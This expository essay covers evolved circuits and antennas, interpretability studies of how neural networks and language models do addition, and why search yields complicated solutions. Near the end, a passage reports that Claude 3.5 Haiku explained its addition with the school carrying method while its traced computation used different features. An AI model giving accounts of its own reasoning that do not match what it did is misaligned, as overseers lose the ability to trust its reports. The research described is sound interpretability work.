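In 2002 Layzell and Jon Bird, also at Sussex, described an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave on its own. Engineers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor, which takes a known time to charge, but Bird and Layzell supplied only transistors, on a board whose switches could connect them in a vast number of ways.

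Some circuits scored well but did not oscillate. An oscilloscope showed that their outputs were weak signals with a rapidly changing frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that the circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, with the circuit board's copper tracks acting as an aerial.

Two features of the scoring made this possible. First, it rewarded stronger output, so a circuit that amplified stray noise did better than one that did nothing, and amplifiers could spread through the population before anything oscillated. Second, each test lasted only 2 milliseconds. A 25 kHz wave completes 50 cycles in that time, which is enough to measure its frequency but not to show whether it will last. If a signal from a computer changed frequency ten times a second, only about one test in 50 would include a change, and the signal would look steady in the rest.

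The score also didn't depend on where the wave came from. A longer test would have exposed the unsteady signals, but a circuit that picked up a steady 25 kHz transmission would still have passed. To rule out such a circuit, the researchers would have had to run the tests inside a metal enclosure or with the computers off.

The radio is an aerial connected to an amplifier, a simple mechanism that any electrical engineer would recognise. It surprised people because they were looking for an oscillator. It is also fragile, since it stops working when somebody switches off a computer in the room.

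The circuits that did oscillate were harder to explain than the exploit from the same experiment. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) quotes Bird and Layzell as saying that "it has proved difficult to clarify exactly how these circuits" worked. When they replaced the transistors in one circuit with others of the same type, its frequency changed by as much as 30 per cent. A simulation that included the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit did not oscillate. Strangeness alone therefore did not show whether a circuit was a valid solution or an exploit.

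### The ST5 antenna

In March 2006 NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission to study the Earth's magnetic field. They carried an antenna that looks like a badly bent paper clip. Gregory Hornby, Jason Lohn, Derek Linden and others had evolved it at NASA's Ames Research Center.

The antenna had to transmit at 8,470 MHz and receive at about 7,209 MHz, cover a wide range of directions, and fit into a space about 15 centimetres wide and high. Each candidate was a list of instructions for shaping a wire, such as extending it by a certain length or turning it by a certain angle. Standard electromagnetic simulation software then predicted how well the shape would perform. The instructions did not favour straight lines, regular curves or any other shape an engineer would find natural.

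The team also tried to avoid the problem that had affected Thompson's circuit. No workshop can bend a wire exactly as specified, so the algorithm evaluated each design several times with small random errors in the wire's angles and thickness. It used the worst result as the fitness, which penalized designs that worked only with perfect bends. Antennas evolved with these errors also tended to work over a wider band of frequencies than those evolved without them.

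A contractor had designed a conventional antenna for the mission, with four wires wound into a helix. Each satellite needed two antennas. The Ames team measured an efficiency of 38 per cent with two conventional antennas, 80 per cent with one conventional and one evolved, and 93 per cent with two evolved. The team estimated that the evolved antenna took about three person-months of work and the conventional one about five. Both comparisons come from the team that evolved the antenna and concern one contractor's design, so they do not show that evolution beats antenna engineers in general. But the evolved antenna also met the mission's requirements and worked in space, which is a more demanding test than any of the circuits above had to pass.

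The ST5 antenna is unfamiliar but not complex or fragile. It is a single piece of bent wire, and software can calculate the current at every point along it. However, there is no simple explanation of why each bend is where it is. An engineer knows roughly what will happen if the turns of a helical antenna are wider or closer together. There are no such rules for the bent wire, so it is hard to adapt by hand.

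Before the launch, NASA changed the planned orbit, and the first evolved antenna, which had four arms, no longer suited the mission. The team changed the requirements in the fitness function, switched to a single arm, and ran the search again. They had a new prototype in about a month, so for this antenna, repeating the search was an adequate substitute for knowing how to modify the result.

Evolved designs are not always strange. Lohn told Salon that a number of algorithms had arrived at designs that other inventors had already patented.

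### Radio-frequency chips

The chips in phones and radar equipment contain small metal structures that filter, split and combine high-frequency signals. An engineer usually picks a known type of structure, such as a pair of coupled loops, and adjusts its dimensions. In a 2024 article in *Nature Communications*, Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, describe a method that instead divides the available area into small squares and determines which to fill with metal. Even a 16-by-16 grid has 2²⁵⁶ possible patterns, or about 10⁷⁷.

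Simulating the physics of each pattern would take far too long for a search that tries a great many. The researchers therefore trained a neural network on simulated examples to predict a new pattern's electrical behaviour almost immediately. The search generates patterns, the network predicts how they will behave, and a design is ready in minutes. The resulting patterns look like random blotches. The researchers also used such structures in complete amplifier circuits for very high frequencies, and they had chips made and measured them.

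Unlike the ST5 search, this method relies on a network that only approximates the physics, so a search for the highest score will tend to find patterns whose performance the network overestimates. Sengupta has warned that some of the proposed designs do not work and that human engineers have to catch them. A full simulation can expose most such errors before manufacture, and measurements on the finished chip can expose the rest.

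He has also said that people cannot really understand the structures. That is true of the shapes, but the physical laws that govern them are well known, and an engineer can simulate any of the patterns as accurately as a conventional one. The timing of Thompson's circuit was harder to explain, because no simulation reproduced it. Engineers still have no rule for improving a blotchy chip. If a finished amplifier misses its target by a few per cent, an engineer cannot tell from the pattern which piece of metal to move, and in practice has to simulate many small changes or run the search again.

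## How trained neural networks do simple arithmetic

Thompson's circuit was hard to explain because it depended on the physics of one particular chip. A neural network has no such hidden physics, and researchers can read every weight, record every intermediate value, change any of them and run the network again. But nothing labels what each weight is for. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out a network's procedure from its weights. One of the field's most complete results concerns a task that a programmer can solve in one line of code.

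The task is modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which counting starts again from zero at a fixed number *p*, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 is 1. An ordinary program adds the two numbers, divides by *p* and keeps the remainder. With a modulus of 7, 5 plus 4 is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to add numbers with a modulus of 113. A transformer's attention layers copy information between positions in the input, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers do calculations at each position. This network had one layer of each kind. It received two numbers and an equals sign, gave each of the 113 possible answers a score, and chose the answer with the highest score. The numbers were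 represented as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4, and the network had to learn their order from the examples.

### Addition by rotation

The trained network represents each number as an angle, like the position of a clock hand, and adds the angles. This is a roundabout method for a person, though perhaps not for a network, which has no built-in way to take a remainder. It has four steps:

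1. Convert *a* and *b* into the cosines and sines of the angles 2π*ka*/*p* and 2π*kb*/*p*. The whole number *k* is the frequency, and it sets how far round the circle each step from one number to the next goes.
2. Combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*.
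3. For every candidate answer *c*, turn the summed angle back by the angle of *c*. A third identity of the same kind gives the score cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*).
4. Add up the scores for several frequencies and choose the *c* with the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. The score is therefore 1 only if *a* + *b* − *c* is zero or a multiple of *p*, which is when *c* is the right answer. The network needs no separate step to compute the remainder, because a full turn brings the hand back to where it started.

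Take *p* = 7, *a* = 5, *b* = 4 and *k* = 1. One step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 sits at 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and the number 4 at 205.7 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The first identity gives

(−0.22) × (−0.90) − (−0.97) × (−0.43) ≈ 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22

for the cosine of the sum, and the second gives 0.97 for its sine. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, where the number 2 sits. The table shows the resulting score for each candidate, along with the scores for two other frequencies.

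| Candidate *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.0** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With *k* = 1 alone, the answer 2 scores 1.00, while its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62. That gap is large enough with seven numbers, but with 113 numbers the neighbours would score 0.998, and a tiny error anywhere in the calculation could change which answer scores highest. Using several frequencies solves this, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores badly at another.

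Nanda and colleagues found that their network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 52, each step goes nearly halfway round the circle, so the right answer's immediate neighbours score close to −1. If all five frequencies counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and no wrong answer would total more than about 2.6.

Another run of the same training can produce a different set of numbers from these five. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), each neuron in such a network comes to specialise in a single frequency, and the random starting weights determine which frequencies the network ends up using.

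### How the researchers confirmed it

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activity throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. They then checked how well the formula fitted the network's output, which consists of 113 scores for each of 12,769 pairs of numbers. A sum of five cosine waves, each with one adjustable coefficient, accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in these scores. Most MLP neurons (433 of 512) closely followed a single frequency each.

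A good fit does not prove that the network uses the waves, because a pattern can be present without affecting the network's answers. The researchers therefore removed parts of the calculation to see what would fail, a method called ablation. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the error rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five, the already tiny error fell by 70 per cent, so the rest of the scores had evidently been making the network slightly less accurate. When they deleted the cosine and sine directions for all five frequencies from the output of the MLP layer, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

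The main results held for networks with other depths and other prime moduli. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) repeats such checks on networks trained with a modulus of 31 and different rules for adjusting the weights. Under one of these rules, the network relied on its leading frequencies, like the network trained with the ordinary rule, but spread its computation over more of them.

### Grokking

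The network took time to find this method. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the possible pairs, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right and nearly every other pair wrong, as it would if it had memorised the examples. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose abruptly to almost 100 per cent after thousands more passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking, and Power and others first reported it in 2022.

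To see what happened during the long wait, Nanda and colleagues made two measurements on saved copies of the network. For one, they kept only the five final frequencies in the scores and recorded the error. For the other, they removed those frequencies and recorded the error on the training pairs, which shows how much the network still depended on memory.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its ordinary training and test errors barely changed, but it relied less on memory and more on the waves. From 9,400 to 14,000 passes, the memorised part faded and the test accuracy jumped. The rotation method had formed well before the jump, but until then the remains of the memorised solution interfered with the answers to unseen pairs.

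Weight decay seems to have driven the change. This common training technique shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a network keeps large weights only where they reduce the error enough to offset the shrinking. Memorising thousands of separate pairs takes more total weight than using five waves, so once both methods answered the training pairs correctly, weight decay favoured the waves. Nanda and colleagues found that the jump came later with less weight decay, and never came without weight decay or some similar restraint. When they supplied enough training pairs, there was no delay, and the training and test errors fell together.

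The idea of two competing solutions has also led to successful predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, credits Varma and others with predicting and then confirming two new effects in 2023. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised returns to memorising if training continues on too few examples. In semi-grokking, the delayed improvement stops at a middling accuracy.

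Grokking is much less surprising to someone who can see the waves growing than to someone who watches only the test accuracy. But Nanda and colleagues needed the five frequencies from the finished network to measure that growth, so they could not have used the measurement to forecast the jump. They also had no general way to predict when the jump would happen. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty by measuring what share of the variation in the network's internal activity depends only on the sum *a* + *b*, which requires no knowledge of the final frequencies.

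### The clock and the pizza

A slightly different network can learn a different method from the same examples. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of small transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In the other, they held the attention constant, so it always mixed the two inputs in the same way. Both networks arranged the numbers on circles. The ordinary one then added angles as described above, which they call the Clock algorithm. The one with constant attention used a different method, which they call the Pizza algorithm.

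The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. For all pairs with the same sum, these midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, and the areas around these lines divide the disc like slices of a pizza. The network has to determine which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint.

The weakness of this method is that two numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre, where all the slices meet. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums differ. In the formula for the score, this appears as an extra factor that depends on the difference between the inputs:

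- Clock: cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)
- Pizza: |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

The table applies both formulas to pairs that sum to 2 with a modulus of 7, and gives the score for the correct answer.

| Pair | Clock, *k* = 1 | Pizza, *k* = 1 | Pizza, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 and 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 0 and 2 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
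| 6 and 3 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

The numbers 6 and 3 are nearly opposite at the first frequency, so the pair gets a weak score there, but the second frequency makes up for it. Zhong and colleagues saw the same compensation in their network, which answered 32.8 per cent of the pairs correctly with only one circle left in place and 91.4 per cent with three. The Clock network needed three circles to get every pair right.

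The algorithm a network learns depends on what it can easily calculate. The Clock algorithm multiplies values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible, while the Pizza algorithm needs only an absolute value, which ordinary neurons can easily provide. When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, the networks switched abruptly from one algorithm to the other. Some networks used neither algorithm and arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

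These results also show why it helps to compare a fitted formula with alternatives. For single circles of the Pizza network, the Clock formula accounted for about 75 per cent of the variation in the scores, while the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent. Without that comparison, the Clock formula might have passed for a reasonable explanation.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the various solutions are versions of a single abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how a few remainders can identify a number. Among the numbers below 35, for example, only 17 leaves 2 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 7. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows down the answer in its own approximate way, and together the groups identify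 it. This description covers a wider range of networks than either the Clock or the Pizza. Those two still differ, because different pairs of numbers are difficult for each.

### Addition in language models

A language model is trained to continue text, and sums are a tiny part of its training text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the models answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent correctly, respectively.

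Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number as a position on a line combined with positions on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix, so the researchers call this arrangement a generalised helix. The circles' periods suit decimal numbers. In the sum 36 + 59, the circle of period 10 puts 36 at six tenths of a turn and 59 at nine tenths. These add up to one and a half turns, which ends at the position for a last digit of 5. The circle of period 100 puts the sum at 0.95 of a turn, the position for 95, but this is hard to tell from the positions for 94 and 96. The circle of period 10 can distinguish them by their last digits.

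To check that GPT-J uses the helix, researchers transplanted internal values between runs, a technique called activation patching. If the model is working on 12 + 59, for example, they replace its values for 12 with those it had for 36 and measure how much the score for the new answer, 95, rises. On average, transplanting the real values raised the new answer's score by 8.34 units. Transplanting only the helix's approximation of them, which takes nine numbers, raised it by 7.21, or 86 per cent as much. A polynomial approximation with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09.

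They then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. A few attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, copy the helices for the two numbers to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and the later layers turn it into an answer. When the researchers replaced the most important neurons' inputs with fitted waves, roughly 75 per cent of the performance remained.

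They could not find exactly how the model gets from two helices to the helix of their sum. They suspect it uses the trigonometric identities but could not isolate this calculation, and they note that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate it in the small network either. The helix also explained less of the behaviour of Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. For some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than a general-purpose statistical summary of the same size.

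In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. They built a partly interpretable substitute for its MLP layers with 30 million features, which are units that often represent something a person can recognise, such as a number that ends in 9. They could then trace which features influenced which others for a given prompt.

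"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the sum, combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" into "near 92". The other finds the exact last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

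The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the model has to add 36 to 1959 to predict the year of volume 36, which is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This change in the last digit matches the explanation and is stronger evidence for it than the tracing alone.

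Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes. The addition example shows that the two paths exist, but not what share of the model's sums depend on them.

### Waves or rules of thumb

A few months before the helix paper, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each make some answers a little more likely.

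When Llama3-8B calculates 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns in the inputs or the result. No single neuron identifies 158, but many of them raise its score.

Nikankin and colleagues first identified the parts of the model that do arithmetic, which reproduced 96 per cent of its performance. To explain how these parts do the calculation, they took the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation and matched 91 per cent of them to at least one type of rule. They then disabled all the neurons of one type at a time. On problems where the rule should apply, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 per cent, a larger drop than on other problems. The model could usually still answer correctly because many rules support each answer.

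Another experiment disabled neurons from all the rules that should apply to a particular problem. This lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of other important neurons. In Pythia, disabling 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

The rules developed gradually during Pythia's training, from the earliest version that could do arithmetic well, and the researchers saw no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method. This differs from the modular addition network, where a general method replaced a memorised one.

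The two accounts are more compatible than they sound. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 follows a simple rule, and its response is also a wave that repeats every 10 numbers. The two groups could well be describing some of the same neurons, one as rules and the other with waves. Lindsey and colleagues' last-digit path fits either description, and it also depends on memorised single-digit sums. The groups still disagree over whether the pieces form one coherent procedure. The response of a neuron for results between 150 and 180 does not repeat at regular intervals, so a few waves describe it poorly.

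The percentages cannot settle this, because they measure different things. The helix's 86 per cent describes how GPT-J represents one of the numbers, while the 91 per cent is the share of neurons that match a rule. The matching is also fairly loose, since a neuron qualifies if its activity overlaps with the rule's pattern by more than 60 per cent. The researchers also chose the types of rule themselves. A stricter test would replace every important neuron with its supposed rule and see whether the model could still do the sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark came closer to such a test with their fitted waves, which lost about a quarter of the performance.

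Neither account explains everything language models do with numbers. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of their arithmetic as an open problem.

### Carrying in longer sums

The models in these studies read a number such as 36 as a single unit. Longer sums raise the problem of carrying. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Qwen3-4B adds three 10-digit numbers. The model writes the total one digit at a time from the left, so it needs each carry before it has written the columns the carry comes from.

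In written addition, a carry is a whole number, but Wen and colleagues found that the model's internal activity varies smoothly with a quantity they call the carry potential. To calculate it for a column, they add up each column to its right, divide the nearest column's sum by 10, the next by 100 and so on, and total the results. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry, 1, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

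Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry potential with some random error and then rounds it down. If the true value is 1.98, an overestimate of 0.02 raises the carry from 1 to 2 and makes the digit one too high, whereas a small error at 1.51 makes no difference. This would explain why the model is so often wrong by exactly one, and why its mistakes cluster where the carry potential is close to a whole number.

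Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity could often recover the correct digit when the model had written a wrong one. A procedure that compared two such signals corrected many of the errors. The study covers one fairly small model, but it goes beyond describing how correct answers arise and also predicts which sums will go wrong.

### The model's own explanation

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the question about 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it got the result. It described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. When the researchers traced the calculation for this longer prompt, they found the same features for rough size and last digit, and no sign of carrying.

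The reply describes a correct way to do the sum, and part of it resembles what happened, since the model did use a stored result for 6 and 9. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to training. The model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, which describe the school method, but it learned to add through adjustments to its weights that made its predictions more accurate. Nothing in this process requires the model's explanation to match its method, and the texts could not have described that method because nobody had yet worked it out.

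This is a single example, in which the model gave 95 as a one-word answer and mentioned carrying only when the researchers then asked for an explanation. If a model instead writes out its working first, each digit it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so the written steps can affect the result.

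## Why search arrives at complicated solutions

The network that adds by rotating angles and Thompson's circuit of unclocked loops both work by methods few people would have chosen. A programmer usually tidies up a working program so that colleagues can read it, while a search stops when the score is good enough or time runs out. This leaves room for complicated solutions, but it does not explain why a search would reach one before a simpler alternative. Researchers have traced several causes for this.

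### When length costs nothing

An objective that measures only results gives the same score to a short program and a long one that do the same job. Whether length matters depends on the rest of the set-up. In Tierra, an artificial world that Tom Ray built in 1990, programs compete to copy themselves, and longer ones take more work to copy. Lehman and colleagues describe parasites that evolved there without copying code of their own. They ran a neighbour's code instead, which made them shorter and easier to copy.

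Avida, a later system of the same kind, can remove this disadvantage of longer genomes. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues gave each digital organism energy in proportion to the number of instructions in its genome. Their starting organism had 50 instructions and used 189 units of energy to copy itself. An organism with 100 instructions that needed 378 units would receive energy twice as fast and so reproduce at the same rate. Some populations eventually solved the hardest task in the experiment, and the genomes that solved it ranged from 49 to 356 instructions.

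Designers can make search favour shorter programs. One common rule, lexicographic parsimony pressure, prefers the shorter of two programs when their fitness is equal. Weight decay had a similar effect on the addition network because it penalized large weights. But favouring short programs can also keep search from reaching a good solution. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018) analyses a test problem in which fitness rises only after a program has gained several parts of the right kind. Until then, each part adds only length, so the rule tends to remove it before the program gains the others. More lenient selection, which allows growth that doesn't yet improve fitness, can reach the solution.

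### How much of the search space a solution fills

A search is likely to find a common solution before a rare one. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici saw this effect in small robots with two wheels and two light sensors. A well-known design by Valentino Braitenberg drives each wheel from the sensor on the opposite side. If the light is on the left, the left sensor receives more of it, the right wheel turns faster, and the robot turns left towards the light. Watson and Ficici let evolution set the connection strengths to see whether it would find this design. According to Lehman and colleagues, the evolved robots reached the light, but some drove there backwards and others kept spinning as they approached.

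The two researchers found that an extremely large share of the possible connection strengths produces spinning, while only a tiny share produces Braitenberg's solution. A steering robot has to switch between turning slightly clockwise and slightly anticlockwise, which requires a delicate balance. A spinning robot only has to tighten or loosen its curve as the light changes.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of all settings produce spinning towards the light, 0.1 per cent produce steering towards it, and a search starts with 50 random settings. The chance that at least one produces spinning is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent, while the chance that at least one produces steering is about 5 per cent. The search will therefore usually find a spinning solution, which selection can then improve, before it has tested any that steer.

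Spinning was also better than steering in several ways. It still worked at high motor speeds, where a steering robot could not correct its course quickly enough. Spinning robots were less likely to get stuck in corners, and the method coped better with differences between individual robots. This tolerance probably has the same cause as the early discovery of spinning. Most small changes to a spinner produce another spinner, and a slightly weak motor has much the same effect as a slightly different connection strength.

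The way the robots bred may have helped too. *Embodied Evolution* (Watson, Ficici and Pollack, 2002) describes eight robots that passed genetic material to one another while driving around on an electrified floor, with no central computer to choose the parents. A controller that suited only one robot's motors would presumably have spread poorly. In the experiments, the evolved controllers outperformed one designed by hand.

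A spinning robot's controller can be simple even though its track looks needlessly elaborate. Evolution was setting only the strengths of the controller's connections, and a robot that spins can have as few connections as one that steers.

### Inherited parts

Some complications are left over from earlier stages of a search. Peter Krcah evolved simulated swimming creatures, and one of them had a small fin on its back that looked carefully placed but had no apparent use. The fin had started as a large random block very early in the creature's ancestry. Mutations could shrink or move a body part but never delete it, so once the block began to interfere with swimming, a series of mutations shrank it to the smallest size allowed and moved it to where it did the least harm.

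Unlike the leftover in the fin's case, the leftovers that Lenski and colleagues studied were useful. Their organisms could earn extra energy by performing logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The largest reward was for EQU, which outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. An Avida genome is a sequence of instructions of 26 types. Only one type, nand, is a logical operation, and it outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. An exhaustive search showed that EQU takes at least five nand operations. The table shows the steps of one way to do it for a single pair of bits, A and B.

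| A | B | N1 = A nand B | N2 = A nand N1 | N3 = B nand N1 | N4 = N2 nand N3 | EQU = N4 nand N4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The program also has to read the inputs, move intermediate results around and output the answer. The shortest version the researchers could write took 19 instructions. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The evolved versions used between 17 and 43 instructions, with a median of 28, so most were a good deal longer than the handwritten one. The researchers counted instructions by blanking out one at a time and checking whether EQU still worked. This method misses any instruction that has a backup elsewhere in the genome, and they found that it had undercounted the version listed at 17.

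The extra length reflects how the programs evolved. Lenski and colleagues also rewarded eight simpler functions, and in every population where EQU appeared, at least four of these had evolved first. In the population they examined most closely, the first organism to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. When the researchers rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it, even though the 19-instruction program was available in principle and these populations tested more genomes on average.

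Evolution sometimes reached EQU through a harmful mutation. In the same population, one mutation destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND, a simple function that earned energy, and cut its fitness by more than half. The next mutation in that line produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. EQU depended on an earlier harmful mutation in this way in three of the 23 cases. Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, barred harmful mutations from some digital populations, and the unrestricted populations reached higher fitness.

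A copying error can also double a genome's length, as happened in another Avida experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe. An organism copies itself one instruction at a time, in a loop that checks after each copy whether it has reached the end. A mutation put a second copy instruction into the loop, so it checked only after every two copies. In a genome of 51 instructions, the loop would check after 50 and 52 copies and miss the end. It would then go round the circular genome again and stop after 102 copies, at twice the original length.

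### Padding as protection

Researchers in genetic programming, the evolution of computer programs, have long struggled with bloat. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018), following an earlier textbook, defines bloat as growth in a program without a significant return in fitness. Lehman and colleagues recall that early evolved programs became so large that testing them made the search extremely slow. Much of the code could be deleted without changing what the programs did.

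Junk can be an advantage because mutations that hit it do no harm. Suppose each child is a copy of its parent with one random line changed. Suppose any change to 20 of the lines does damage, and changes to the others have no effect.

| Lines in the program | Lines that matter | Children that work like the parent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0% |
| 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 100 | 20 | 80% |
| 200 | 20 | 90% |

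All four programs have the same fitness, but they differ in how many working children they can expect to have. If damaged children leave no descendants, a 200-line program has 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125 times as many working children as a 100-line one. After ten generations, its descendants will have multiplied about 3.2 times as much. Selection therefore favours padding, even though the objective does not reward it.

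The argument depends on how mutation works. If every line has its own 1 per cent chance of changing, all 20 important lines survive with a probability of 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, however long the program is. Stevenson tested this in *The Struggle for Existence* (2023) with simulated foragers controlled by evolving programs. In one setting, the foragers lived only long enough to execute two instructions, so any later instructions never ran. Each child received at most one mutation. A two-instruction program dominated at first, but after 20,000 generations longer programs replaced it, even though they executed identical code. When Stevenson applied mutation to each instruction separately, the longer programs lost their advantage.

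His short paper presents one representative run, and its programs did not exchange parts, although programs in genetic programming usually do. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) reviews work on a cause of bloat other than protection. This cause operates when a program needs a certain minimum size to be any good. Exchanging parts produces some programs below that size, selection removes them, and the survivors are longer on average. Both explanations would predict a 1994 finding, also cited in the review, that programs grow in proportion to the strength of selection and do not bloat when selection does not depend on fitness.

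Bloat makes programs longer without necessarily making them work in a more complicated way. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) followed tree-shaped programs for thousands of generations. It found that the part affecting the output stayed fairly stable in size, typically a few hundred elements near the root, while large ineffective branches shielded it from disruption. Cutting off these branches would leave a much smaller program that did the same thing. The evolved EQU programs can't be shortened this way, because the count of 17 to 43 includes only instructions whose removal breaks the function.

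### The bias towards simple outcomes

There is also evidence that search favours simplicity. Kamal Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis argued in 2018 that when many inputs can produce each output, random inputs are much more likely to produce simple outputs than complex ones, a tendency they call simplicity bias. As with the spinning robots, the explanation depends on how much of the search space leads to each result.

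Suppose a computer reads 100 random bits as a program, and 20 particular bits at the start make it print a regular pattern and stop. The other 80 bits can be anything, so 2⁸⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs print that pattern. That is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. A jumbled output that takes all 100 bits to specify comes from one input in 2¹⁰⁰.

The general form of the result is an upper limit on the probability *P*(*x*) that a random input produces the output *x*:

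*P*(*x*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*x*) − *b*)

Here *K*(*x*) is an estimate of the output's complexity, and *a* and *b* are constants for the system. If *a* is 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the limit. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) reports that the limit works very well for systems as different as folding RNA molecules and a model of financial trading. Iain Johnston and others argued in 2022 that the same bias helps explain why simple, symmetrical structures are so common in biology.

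A neural network's weights determine the function it computes, meaning the output it gives for every possible input. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez et al., 2018) argues that far more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complex ones. This would help to explain why a large network often finds a rule that also works on new examples, even though it could memorise its training examples in countless ways.

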